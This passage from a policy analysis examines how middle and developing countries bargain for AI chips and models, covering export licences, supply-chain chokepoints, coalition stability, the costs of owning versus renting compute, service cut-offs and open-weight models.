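An American licence is not the obstacle for most African countries. Kenya can already import AI chips without one, but the large cloud companies still offer none for rent there. Its national AI strategy for 2025–30 calls for computing infrastructure in the country and for models that reflect Kenyan data and languages, but Kenya would still need money for the servers.

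In April 2025, 49 African countries endorsed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. The African Union, which had adopted a continental AI strategy a year earlier, supports this approach. The largest commercial plan at the time was much smaller. Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company, announced that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and about 12,000 across five countries, including Kenya, over the following years. Even if all 12,000 were H100s, they would be less than 0.1 per cent of the world's compute in January 2026.

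The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries at the United Nations, asks for finance, training and technology on favourable terms, and generally opposes unilateral restrictions on technology trade. China works closely with the group and in 2024 sponsored a UN resolution on helping developing countries use AI, which more than 140 states supported. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Such votes show broad support for a UN role, but they are weaker evidence of what governments would give up for it, because voting yes required them to give up almost nothing.

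Kenya has shown its priorities partly through regulation. Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Kenya can impose such duties without having chips, and they give it some influence over foreign models that its people will use anyway. But strict duties could also make foreign companies slower to offer their services there, so Kenya may find it hard to combine tough rules with cheap access.

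Money for AI in Africa may come from other countries without chip factories. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the UAE promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. But if the UAE spends the money on services that run in Abu Dhabi, African users will get access to AI while the chips and much of the business stay in the Gulf.

### Where the demands conflict

These countries can agree that access to AI should be fairer, but they are much less likely to agree on what to do with the next shipment of chips, because meeting any one demand would leave someone else worse off.

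| Demand | Mainly from | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quick licences for very large orders | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Thailand | Smaller buyers, who would wait longer |
| Lasting freedom from licences | EU, Switzerland, Britain, Canada | Countries that still need licences |
| Special access for vetted companies | Singapore | Operators that can't pass or afford the checks |
| Capacity reserved for local users | Brazil | Data-centre owners and their foreign customers |
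| Subsidised compute | African Union, Kenya, G77 | Donors, or suppliers who sell below the market price |

Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 H100s left after serving its American customers, worth $3.4 billion at their release price. Data-centre companies in Malaysia could buy them all at that price if they had licences. If African universities got 10,000 at half price, someone would have to cover the other $170 million, and the Malaysian companies would get 10 per cent fewer chips. The universities would also need money for electricity and staff, so a right to buy at the ordinary price would be of little use to them.

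Now suppose that German companies, which need no licence, want the same 100,000 chips. Germany's exemption puts them ahead of the Malaysian buyers because Malaysia doesn't have one. An exempt ally therefore has little reason to fight for equal treatment, even if it sympathises with Malaysia. The European Commission's protest in 2025 was about the EU's own members, not quotas for India or Kenya.

The hosts are also competing with each other. Thailand's investment board was reassured that Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia face the same rule. If Singapore's talks led to easier access for companies that accept American checks, Washington could ask the other three to accept checks too. That would hurt Malaysia more than the others, since some of its projects depend on Chinese demand. If the four negotiated together, they would have to reconcile Singapore's offer of inspections with Anwar's refusal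 to shut out Chinese investors.

Some interests overlap. India, Brazil and Kenya would all gain if foreign data centres had to reserve part of their capacity for local users, and the UAE could pay for African projects that the US and the EU won't fund. But these are bargains over particular projects, which countries can make without agreeing on a formula for dividing the world's compute.

### Does anyone have a position on a cap?

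No government appears to have taken a public position on a cap on chips or robots agreed between the United States and China. The statements about the November rule concern licences, customers and investment, and the BRICS call for fair access does not mention a limit on the total.

Governments haven't named the share they want partly because neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a cap. Naming one would also mean accepting that the two powers have the right to set the total, and it could annoy Washington while a country's companies wait for licences. A cap would still matter to these countries. Malaysia's plans depend on filling ever more data centres, so it would have good reason to resist a tight cap, whereas Kenya might welcome one if it came with permits it could sell.

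For now, these governments have even less reason to speak up about robots, because a company in Brazil or Malaysia can still buy as many Chinese robots as it can afford.

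## What bargaining power can these countries build?

A government has a better chance of getting chips if Washington or Beijing needs something from it. The Netherlands has chip-making machines, the Gulf states have energy and money, and the Democratic Republic of Congo has cobalt. Whether any of these gives a country leverage depends on how hard the asset is to replace, how long that would take, what the country loses by withholding it, and how the other side can retaliate.

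The first two set a rough upper limit on what a threat can win:

largest concession = other side's loss per month × months until it finds a replacement

Suppose a country refuses to supply a part, the refusal costs the United States $1 billion a month, and finding another supplier would take a year. The US government would rather wait than make a concession that cost it more than $12 billion. If the refusing country lost $3 billion in sales and $10 billion to American tariffs over that year, even a concession worth $12 billion would not cover its losses.

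The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for the power to cut others off from the hub of a network. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies the idea to compute, where Nvidia is the obvious hub. Countries without chip factories have to look for chokepoints elsewhere. The replacement times in this table are rough judgements.

| Asset | Main holders | Time to replace | Main weakness |
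|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and optics | Netherlands, Germany | Ten years or more | American parts and American military protection |
| Energy and sites | Gulf states, Canada, Nordic countries | One to three years | Many rival hosts |
| Capital | Gulf states, Norway | Months | Other investors |
| Minerals | DR Congo, Indonesia, Vietnam | Two to ten years | Stockpiles and substitutes |
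| Large markets | EU, India, Brazil | No replacement | Tariffs, or companies that stay away |
| Specialised industry and data | Japan, Germany | Five to ten years | New factories elsewhere |
| Consent to inspection | Any country with chips | No replacement | Sanctions |

### Chip-making machines

ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are the hardest item on the list to replace. They depend on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, so Germany as well as the Netherlands could restrict the supply of machines. But the light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and the US government could block its export.

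A refusal to sell machines would also take a while to have an effect, because chip factories could keep using the machines they have and would need new ones only to expand. Withholding spare parts and repairs would affect production sooner.

Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it began to require export licences for some less advanced ones. China accounted for over a third of ASML's €28 billion in sales in 2024, so the controls put a lot of Dutch income at risk. The blogger guywj concludes in *The Future's Not Set* that control of these machines gave the Netherlands almost no leverage and attracted more American pressure, because the United States could escalate in security, trade and finance.

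In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, in the same week that it was lobbying against the MATCH Act, a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Joining did not settle the dispute over the bill (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*). The Dutch record is good evidence that owning a chokepoint doesn't deter pressure. It is weaker evidence about the effect of using one, because the Dutch government has never threatened to withhold ASML's machines from American or Taiwanese factories.

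### Energy, sites and money

Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other input to AI, since a shortage of electricity could limit even the United States by 2030. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, and cool weather in Canada, Sweden and Finland reduces the electricity that data centres need. The UAE's arrangement for up to 500,000 chips a year is the best example of this leverage so far, though the UAE also offered money and political loyalty.

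Data centre sites are easier to replace than lithography machines. If Sweden asked too much for hosting a data centre, the company could go to Finland or Norway. Once the company has built a data centre, moving becomes expensive and the host country gains bargaining power, but the company will have foreseen this and asked for protection in its contract.

Russia's experience with gas shows the risk of relying on energy for leverage. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports in 2021 and cut deliveries the next year. High prices badly hurt German industry, but Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months (Leicht 2026, *The Moonshot*), and Russia lost most of its best gas market.

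Money is the easiest asset to replace. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pledged more than $2 trillion between them, spread over several years and many industries, while five American technology companies expect to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone. Forethought suggests that middle powers invest in AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. The deal would have to include this guarantee because ordinary shares don't. Norway's state fund, for example, owns more than 1 per cent of Nvidia, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars, but this gives Norway no right to its chips.

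### Minerals, markets and know-how

China's licence requirement for rare-earth exports stopped car production lines abroad within weeks, and it is the clearest recent success of mineral leverage. In October 2025 China extended the requirement to foreign products with even traces of Chinese material, according to Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*. It suspended the new rules a month later in a truce with the United States, which also made concessions. But China also refines the metals it mines, and it can withstand American retaliation better than most countries.

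The Democratic Republic of Congo mines around three quarters of the world's cobalt, which many batteries contain. It stopped exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October. The quota for 2026 is 96,600 tonnes, less than half of what the country mined in 2024. The price more than doubled, so Congo earned more per tonne, but it did not get any compute. The restrictions also give battery makers another reason to switch to batteries without cobalt. Vietnam restricts exports of unprocessed rare earths as part of a long-term plan to move from assembling chips to making them, Asia Times reports. The plan depends on foreign companies building plants in Vietnam, and rare earths alone are unlikely to persuade them.

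A government with a large market can get a company to change how its service works, because the company would find that market hard to replace. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT, and about four weeks later OpenAI restored it with new privacy notices and controls. Collecting money from companies is harder. Canada planned to start collecting a digital services tax in June 2025, which would initially have cost American companies about $2 billion. President Trump broke off trade talks, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payment was due.

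Schwab and colleagues report Leicht's view that domestic regulation never gave middle powers much leverage over frontier developers, and that using it as leverage now does more harm than good. Italy's success suggests he overstates this a little, at least for modest demands. But Italy was dealing with a company that wanted more users. Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, so it has little reason to accept conditions to gain one more market.

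Specialised industry might be more valuable in the long run. In a post from January 2025, Leicht argues that AI mostly multiplies what an economy can already do, so an ally with many factories gives it more to multiply. Manufacturing adds about $3 trillion a year to the American economy, nearly $5 trillion to China's, and $2 trillion to those of Japan, Germany and South Korea together. The United States would start about level with China if it could count on those three allies, but alone it would need AI that multiplied factory output by about two thirds more than China's AI did. The argument weakens if robots let the United States build new factories quickly.

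Some industrial chokepoints are little known. Liu (2026) reports in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon for China, although China is the largest producer of the raw material. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with countries' positions in the supply chain and found that, in some countries, the positions the government holds differ from those its policy mentions. Such a government could give away a useful position in a trade deal or let a foreign company buy it.

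Factory data is valuable too, because a robot can't learn a production process from the internet. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing AI models for robots and industry. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that rival companies can train a model together without the raw data leaving their plants. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so the US government could still delay the project.

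### Consent to inspection

Any agreement to cap chips would need inspectors in many countries, and each government could ask for something in return for letting them in. No country has yet made such a trade over AI, but North Korea made one over nuclear technology. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under inspection in exchange for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The oil often arrived late, and the reactors were unfinished when the agreement collapsed after 2002.

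North Korea could ask for so much because it had a reactor that could produce material for bombs. A university cluster of 64 chips in Uruguay worries nobody, so the great powers would offer little in return for inspecting it. They might also treat a country that refused inspection as guilty and impose sanctions. Countries with large data centres have the most to gain from such a bargain, but they also depend most on the next shipment of chips.

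### Two threats that wore off

In July 2019, during a dispute over Korean forced labour under Japanese colonial rule, Japan tightened its licensing rules for exporting three chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies supplied about 90 per cent of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a lithography machine prints on, and about 70 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers. Samsung and SK Hynix relied on both chemicals.

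South Korea's chip factories kept running by using up stocks and finding other suppliers, while the government paid for production at home. By 2022, imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen by almost nine tenths from their 2018 level, but more than three quarters of South Korea's photoresist still came from Japan. Liu cites the episode as a case of coercion that broke up a regional supply chain, which is true of hydrogen fluoride. Photoresist was harder to copy, so Japan kept most of its position in that market even after trying to use it as leverage. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, when a new South Korean government was repairing relations.

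The Dutch dispute over Nexperia went wrong much faster. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it block the company's decisions, because it feared the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages about 70 per cent of its chips. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended the order.

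Although the Dutch government could give orders to the head office, Beijing could stop the deliveries. The chips were technically simple, but carmakers couldn't replace them immediately because they have to test a new supplier's part before using it. A missing chip can therefore hold up a car that, once finished, is worth tens of thousands of euros more than the chip. The case should worry a government that thinks it has a chokepoint because a company has its headquarters in that government's country.

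### Which strategy suits which country?

In 2025, Leicht advised middle powers to hold bottlenecks. Each would buy only enough compute for its most important uses, find an industry that AI makes more valuable, and use that industry to bargain for chips, models and military protection. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls this specialising and lists three other strategies: aligning with one superpower, sharing resources with other middle powers, and hedging by buying from several suppliers.

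The Netherlands is an example of specialising, the UAE of aligning, the EU of sharing and Japan of hedging. Countries that specialise have to guess which parts of the supply chain will matter in the 2030s, and then keep control of them. Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind for around $500 million in 2014, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss. Hedging needs skilled staff who can make rival systems work together, and it may make every supplier suspicious.

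Brookings proposes a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea that would concentrate on uses such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price. Liu agrees that no country can build everything itself, and proposes small groups with complementary skills, such as the French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies that make different parts of optical links for AI chips. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) put more weight on using AI well, because they argue that middle powers can win that race.

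In June 2026, the US Commerce Department gave the AI company Anthropic ninety minutes to cut foreigners off from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the order. Neither the UAE's alignment with Washington nor the Netherlands' lithography machines protected their access. A hospital with a second model on its own computers could have carried on, perhaps less well. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does.

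Hedging therefore looks best against a sudden, short cut-off. It would help much less if Washington stopped selling chips for two years, since Huawei has few to spare. Controlling a bottleneck is more useful in a long cut-off, because there is time for withholding the supply to do harm. The coalition for critical uses would not help in either case for some years, since Noetra expects its first large model around 2028.

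The best choice also depends on how fast the best AI models improve and how much better they are than cheap alternatives, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). If the difference is small, a country can do well by adopting whatever is available. If progress is fast and the difference is large, Washington has more reason to restrict access, and a chokepoint may be the only thing that keeps a country supplied. The paper finds chokepoints useful in almost every case.

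This is good advice for Japan, which can both hedge on models and specialise in chemicals, but it is less useful for Kenya, which has no comparable industry. Kenya would probably do better to use open models and get a share of other countries' bargains. Countries can also use diplomacy, which costs less. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, side with different powers on different issues and mediate over rules. This may give them influence over those rules, but it did not keep Singapore off the American list of five countries in November 2026.

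### A wager on one superpower

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that siding with a superpower becomes much riskier if AI can automate AI research, because the leader's advantage would then keep growing until it could overpower every other country. The paper calls this choice a "Vassal's Wager". The ally is betting that its patron will reach superintelligence first, keep it under control and avoid a great war. Even if the patron does all three, the ally would have no recourse if the patron ignored its sovereignty.

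With invented odds of 50 per cent that the patron wins, 80 per cent that it keeps control, 80 per cent that it avoids war and 70 per cent that it treats its ally well, the chance that all four go right is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 22%

But a neutral country would also suffer from a great war or an uncontrollable AI, so it is unfair to count those dangers only against allying with a patron. An ally also risks choosing the wrong patron and gives up the chance to sell its support later. Allying could still be the best of several bad options if the winner treated its allies better than it treated neutral countries. According to the paper, outcomes are also much harder to predict if AI progress stalls before AI can automate research.

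Forethought suggests that US allies keep open the option of dealing with China. If Washington denied them the best AI, they could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. The threat would get attention, but the retaliation could be severe, and countries that rely on American troops would struggle to make the threat credible. Forethought concedes that the idea is far outside what politicians now consider. An ally could at least follow Chatham House's advice to write down what each side owes, and keep enough expertise at home to be able to leave the arrangement.

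### Why coalitions come apart

Countries could pool their chokepoints, as guywj suggests, by combining Dutch machines with Korean memory, Japanese equipment and Canadian energy. Leicht would use a "coercion shield" of this kind to protect a joint frontier AI project. The project would cost about $500 billion over four years and need 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the B200's rating, that is about 6.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly half the world's total in January 2026. If Washington blocked the chips, the project's members would hold back machines and materials. Leicht expects Nvidia to lobby on their side, because it needs those supplies to stay in business.

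Brookings opposes threatening to withhold these supplies because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It may be right about an open threat, but Washington already knows what Dutch chipmaking machines are worth, so a coalition that promised never to withhold them would give up leverage and might get nothing in return.

The larger difficulty is keeping members in. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join his project, and expects the United States to tempt individual members with data centres and exemptions from export controls. Suppose five countries jointly refuse to supply something. Success would be worth $20 billion to each, and American retaliation would cost $25 billion, shared equally among those still refusing. For each member,

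value of staying = chance of success × $20 billion − $25 billion ÷ number of members

If the chance of success starts at 50 per cent and falls by ten points whenever a member leaves, the result is:

| Members | Chance of success | Share of retaliation | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 4 | 40% | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 3 | 30% | $8.3 billion | −$2.3 billion |

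Washington could buy out the first country for a little over $5 billion and the second for a little under $2 billion. The other three would then give up without being paid. In total, Washington would spend about $7 billion to break up a coalition that could have won $100 billion.

Leicht's remedy is for members to commit most of their money and talent at the start, with no way to get it back. If each of the five had paid a $10 billion deposit that it would lose by leaving, the United States would need about $36 billion to break them up. Brookings would similarly give compute, shared models and access to public contracts only to members who keep contributing. It would also have members decide large matters by supermajority, because vetoes let the least ambitious member set the coalition's pace, as Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues.

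A coalition is also harder to break when each member supplies something essential than when they all offer the same thing. If Canada and Norway both refused to host data centres and Norway gave in, the companies could build in Norway. But a chip factory needs both Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist, so if Japan gave in, the Dutch refusal would still stop new factories from opening. Since either country could block new factories alone, the main benefit of acting together would be sharing the retaliation.

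Joint purchasing provokes less retaliation but needs just as much discipline. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and 1% of that, €20 billion, would be twice the public money on offer for Europe's AI gigafactories. Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of certain purchases for several years and open their tenders to each other's companies. Trade law limits how far governments can favour each other's companies, though it has exceptions for security. Airbus succeeded partly because it had capital, a product and firm orders from airlines. Gaia-X, Europe's attempt at a shared cloud, produced standards and pilot projects but no serious competitor to the American companies.

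Countries that order jointly get a better price when sellers compete for the order, but they may not get faster delivery if sellers can't meet demand. The EU bought Covid vaccines jointly and paid less per dose than some other buyers, but AstraZeneca delivered only about a quarter of the doses the EU expected in the first three months of 2021. Nvidia's chips are similarly scarce. Robots are better suited to joint orders for now, since several Chinese companies want to export them and prices are falling.

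Washington may try to stop coalitions before they form. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, telling governments they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The draft was apparently aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but it did not name China, so it could also cover a joint project by Europe and Japan. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

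### Bargaining before the terms are settled

Leicht and Forethought both expect leverage to shrink as AI improves. If AI and robots cut the time needed to copy ASML's machines from ten years to two, the largest concession the Dutch could win would fall by four fifths. The United States also has a reason to settle early. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the US chance to shape how AI spreads as limited and probably shrinking, because other countries are working to depend less on the United States.

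A deal between the United States and China would weaken these countries' position more abruptly. Until the two agree, each loses something if a useful country sides with the other. After a deal, they could pressure that country together, and it would have nobody else to turn to.

A cap would also change which assets give countries bargaining power. If the world stopped adding chips, fewer companies would need new lithography machines or sites with spare power. But the two powers would still need ASML not to supply anyone outside the agreement, so Dutch cooperation would remain valuable even if Dutch sales fell. Consent to inspection would gain the most bargaining power, because it gives countries almost none now and the agreement could not work without it. Countries could get the most in return for their consent after the powers had decided they wanted a cap but before they had written penalties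 for countries that refused to join.

The Netherlands could bargain early by promising to keep supplying chipmaking machines and repairs in return for a written share of any future chip quota. This would do less to encourage substitutes than withholding supply. Japan's licences gave South Korea a reason to find other suppliers, and a Dutch embargo today would give Washington a reason to pay for a rival to ASML. The Netherlands would want the two promises tied together, so that machines and repairs continued only as long as the chips did. A country that can offer only a site or a single mine can't renew its side of the bargain in this way, and should ask to receive more of what it is promised at the start.

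## Does a country need chips on its own soil?

Few users of AI own the chips it runs on. A tax office in Kenya that wants an AI assistant for its staff could pay for access to an American model, or rent chips in Europe and run a model on them. It could also use chips that a foreign company keeps in Kenya, or ask its own government to buy some. These options differ in price and in who can cut off the service.

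| Kind of access | Who can end it | How | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning chips at home | The supplier and its government | Refusing new chips, repairs and software updates | Years |
| Hosting a foreign company's chips | The company and its government | Closing accounts from abroad, or giving the capacity to others | Minutes to days |
| Renting chips abroad | The same, and the country where the chips are | Closing accounts, export rules, sanctions | Minutes to days |
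| Buying the use of a model | The developer, its government and its cloud company | Blocking users or withdrawing the model | Hours |

Chips on a country's own soil are the hardest to take away. Nvidia stated in August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it, that its chips contain no kill switch. If that is true, a supplier's government can only refuse replacements and let the old chips wear out. Meta's records from 2024 show that faulty chips or memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Even if every fault had meant a dead chip, the loss would be about 9 per cent a year, so someone with 10,000 chips and no replacements would still have around 7,500 after three years.

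Hosting chips gives a country much less control than owning them. The company that owns the chips also runs the "control plane", the software that assigns them to customers, and can do so from another continent. S&P Global, a financial research company, considers the control plane the most sensitive component for sovereignty. A Malaysian ministry that rents Microsoft's chips in Johor is therefore almost as exposed as one that rents them in Virginia. Malaysia could tax, inspect or even seize the data centre, but after a seizure it would probably never get another shipment of chips.

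A provider can also harm a customer without closing its account. Gupta (2026) warns in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that a provider could slow a service down or quietly substitute an older model, and then deny it. The customer would find this much harder to prove than a cut-off.

### Counting by territory, owner and supplier

Researchers at Oxford have tried to measure how many countries control the AI chips they use. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), the follow-up to the 2023 census of cloud regions, also recorded the home country of each data centre's owner and who supplied its chips.

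Thirty-three countries have AI chips for rent on their territory. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centres on their own soil that are owned by domestic companies. The United States and China are the only countries whose data centres use chips from a domestic company, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

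A count of regions exaggerates the weight of Chinese companies. They run 30 per cent of the regions, but Epoch AI estimates that they owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The census also leaves out public machines such as Switzerland's Alps, so it understates the control a few governments have. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used money as a rough measure of size and found that American companies operate 48 per cent, by value, of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. About half of the investment in these projects therefore goes to data centres that fall under American law as well as the host country's.

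### The case against building

Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, an essay from 2025, criticises governments that buy chips before deciding what to do with them. He describes four goals that could justify a national build-out:

- running a few services that are too secret, too important or too time-critical to send abroad, such as the control of a power grid
- running all the AI that the country uses
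- training specialised models on confidential data, for example for the army
- training frontier models

Each goal calls for a different kind of data centre. AI for a power grid needs a well-guarded building more than it needs many chips. Running all of a country's AI takes far more compute, though older chips are good enough for much of it, and the government might have to subsidise the service. Negele and colleagues note that electricity alone costs significantly more in Europe than in the United States. Frontier training needs huge numbers of the newest chips, as well as top researchers. Leicht thinks perhaps only Elon Musk's xAI has caught up with the leading developers after starting behind them.

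Most of the national projects he looked at aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, with little special security and no estimate of demand. That is probably more than the sensitive services need, but far too little to compete with the American cloud companies.

A country could also aim to sell compute to others, as oil states sell oil. Leicht suggests that this might require around 5 per cent of the world's supply. He thought the UAE could reach that share in the best case, with about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026. The licences made public in November 2025 covered less than a tenth of that number, so even the strongest candidate seems to be far short of the share it would need.

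Owning chips also leaves a country dependent on whoever makes the next ones. Gupta points out that all the processors in India's public AI programme are foreign. Companies now sell "sovereign AI" packages to governments worried about this dependence. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, surveyed such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that the packages can give a country more control over infrastructure and data, but often shift its dependence rather than end it.

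The chips may also go unused. In early 2025 Chinese media reported that up to 80 per cent of newly built compute in China stood idle, partly because local governments had built data centres without customers. The risk is smaller while chips are as scarce as they have been in 2026, since an owner can rent out any surplus. But a data centre that a government orders now will not open for two or three years, and chips may be less scarce by then.

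The objection that chips age is weaker for public services than for training. A four-year-old chip is of little use to a frontier developer, but it can still run a model that answers questions about tax forms, though it uses more electricity than a newer chip would.

### Ten thousand chips, bought or rented

Suppose a country of 30 million people wants 10,000 B200s for its ministries, schools and hospitals. The prices here are assumed round numbers, and real prices vary a lot.

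| Cost of owning | Assumption | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $500 million, replaced every four years | 125 |
| Building and power supply | $200 million, over 20 years | 10 |
| Electricity | 20 megawatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | 17.5 |
| Staff, repairs and security | | 30 |
| Interest | 5% on an average debt of $350 million | 17.5 |
| Total | | 200 |

This cost hardly changes with use. A renter can pay only for the hours in which the chips are working:

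annual rent = 10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × share of hours used × hourly price

| Share of hours used | $2 an hour | $3 an hour | $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $70 million | $105 million | $175 million |
| 70% | $123 million | $184 million | $307 million |
| 100% | $175 million | $263 million | $438 million |

At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, owning is cheaper only if the chips are in use more than 76 per cent of the time. Most public offices close at night, so 40 per cent may be more realistic, and renting would then cost about half as much as owning. But a customer who rents by the hour has no guarantee that 10,000 chips will be available when demand is high. If the country reserved all of them around the clock, it would pay $263 million a year, and owning would be $63 million cheaper. So renting saves money mainly for a country that can accept some risk of not getting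 the chips it needs.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. An international cap on chips would probably raise rental prices, and at $5 an hour owning would pay off once the chips were in use 46 per cent of the time. If the chips lasted six years instead of four, owning would cost about $160 million a year. A government that had to borrow at 12 per cent would pay about $225 million a year, which is one reason owning looks worse for Kenya than for Norway.

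Ten thousand chips may also be far too many. Suppose each chip generates 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second while serving many users at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported nearly that rate in 2025 for a weaker chip. The 10,000 chips could then generate 1.7 trillion tokens a day, or about 43,000 words per inhabitant. Chatbots in schools and tax offices would be unlikely to use even a tenth of this, and the country could rent that tenth for $26 million a year. Using the data centre's full capacity would require AI agents that work for hours on their own, reading case files or checking invoices.

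### What happened when providers cut access

The counterargument is that a country may want its own chips even if they cost more, for the same reason that armies pay for equipment they hope never to use. The chips keep working during a dispute, and secret data can stay on them, out of reach of the American CLOUD Act and of the Chinese law that makes companies cooperate with state security. A government that can keep its hospitals' AI running can hold out longer in a negotiation. The country's engineers also learn to run large systems and judge foreign suppliers' offers, though they could probably learn most of this on a few hundred chips.

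Events in 2025 and 2026 give this reply some support. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union sanctioned the company because Russia's Rosneft owns almost half of it. An American company was enforcing European policy on a refinery in Gujarat, although India doesn't recognise those sanctions and Nayara had paid for the services. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Two months after that, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, this time without an order from any government, after The Guardian reported that the unit used the company's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

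The cut-off of leading models in June 2026 was faster and affected far more people. The American order against Anthropic came three days after the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't orders Anthropic to disable its newest AI models worldwide*. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

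Customers lost the two models for about two and a half weeks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Foreign customers had to wait until the controls ended. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). By July the administration was dictating who could use the newest models, according to the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that it approves releases. Most countries may be more likely to get new models late than to lose AI altogether.

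Domestic chips would have helped only partly in June. Anthropic doesn't give out copies of its models, so a ministry with its own data centre would have lost access to Fable 5 like everyone else and needed another model to run. Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout, so a ministry without any chips could have switched to those.

Chips can be in more danger at home than abroad. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Gupta describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In 2022, Ukraine moved government records to foreign clouds to protect them from Russian missiles, whereas most sovereignty plans aim to keep computing at home.

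Refusals to sell chips have taken effect more slowly than cloud and model cut-offs. After the American rule of November 2026, new orders stalled, but data centres in Malaysia could go on using the chips they had, and Malaysians could still use American models. The cloud and model cut-offs came within hours or days, though both Nayara and Anthropic's customers got their services back within weeks. These cases support buying a modest number of chips in advance, because it is too late to order them after a cut-off. They give much less support to replacing foreign services altogether.

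### Can open-weight models fill the gap?

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and once a ministry has a copy, no company or government can remotely withdraw it. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and they gained from the American order. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese company z.ai released a new open model days after the order, with a pointed remark about frontier models that suddenly become unavailable, and that its shares rose by over 30 per cent.

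In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that countries shouldn't rely on such models because they are usually a generation behind and Chinese companies could stop releasing them. The gap now looks smaller than he describes. In March 2026, *Two Loops*, from the USCC, a commission that advises the American Congress, described the best American models as only narrowly ahead. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July, scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price.

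However, a downloaded model does nothing without chips. The minimum follows from the model's size:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

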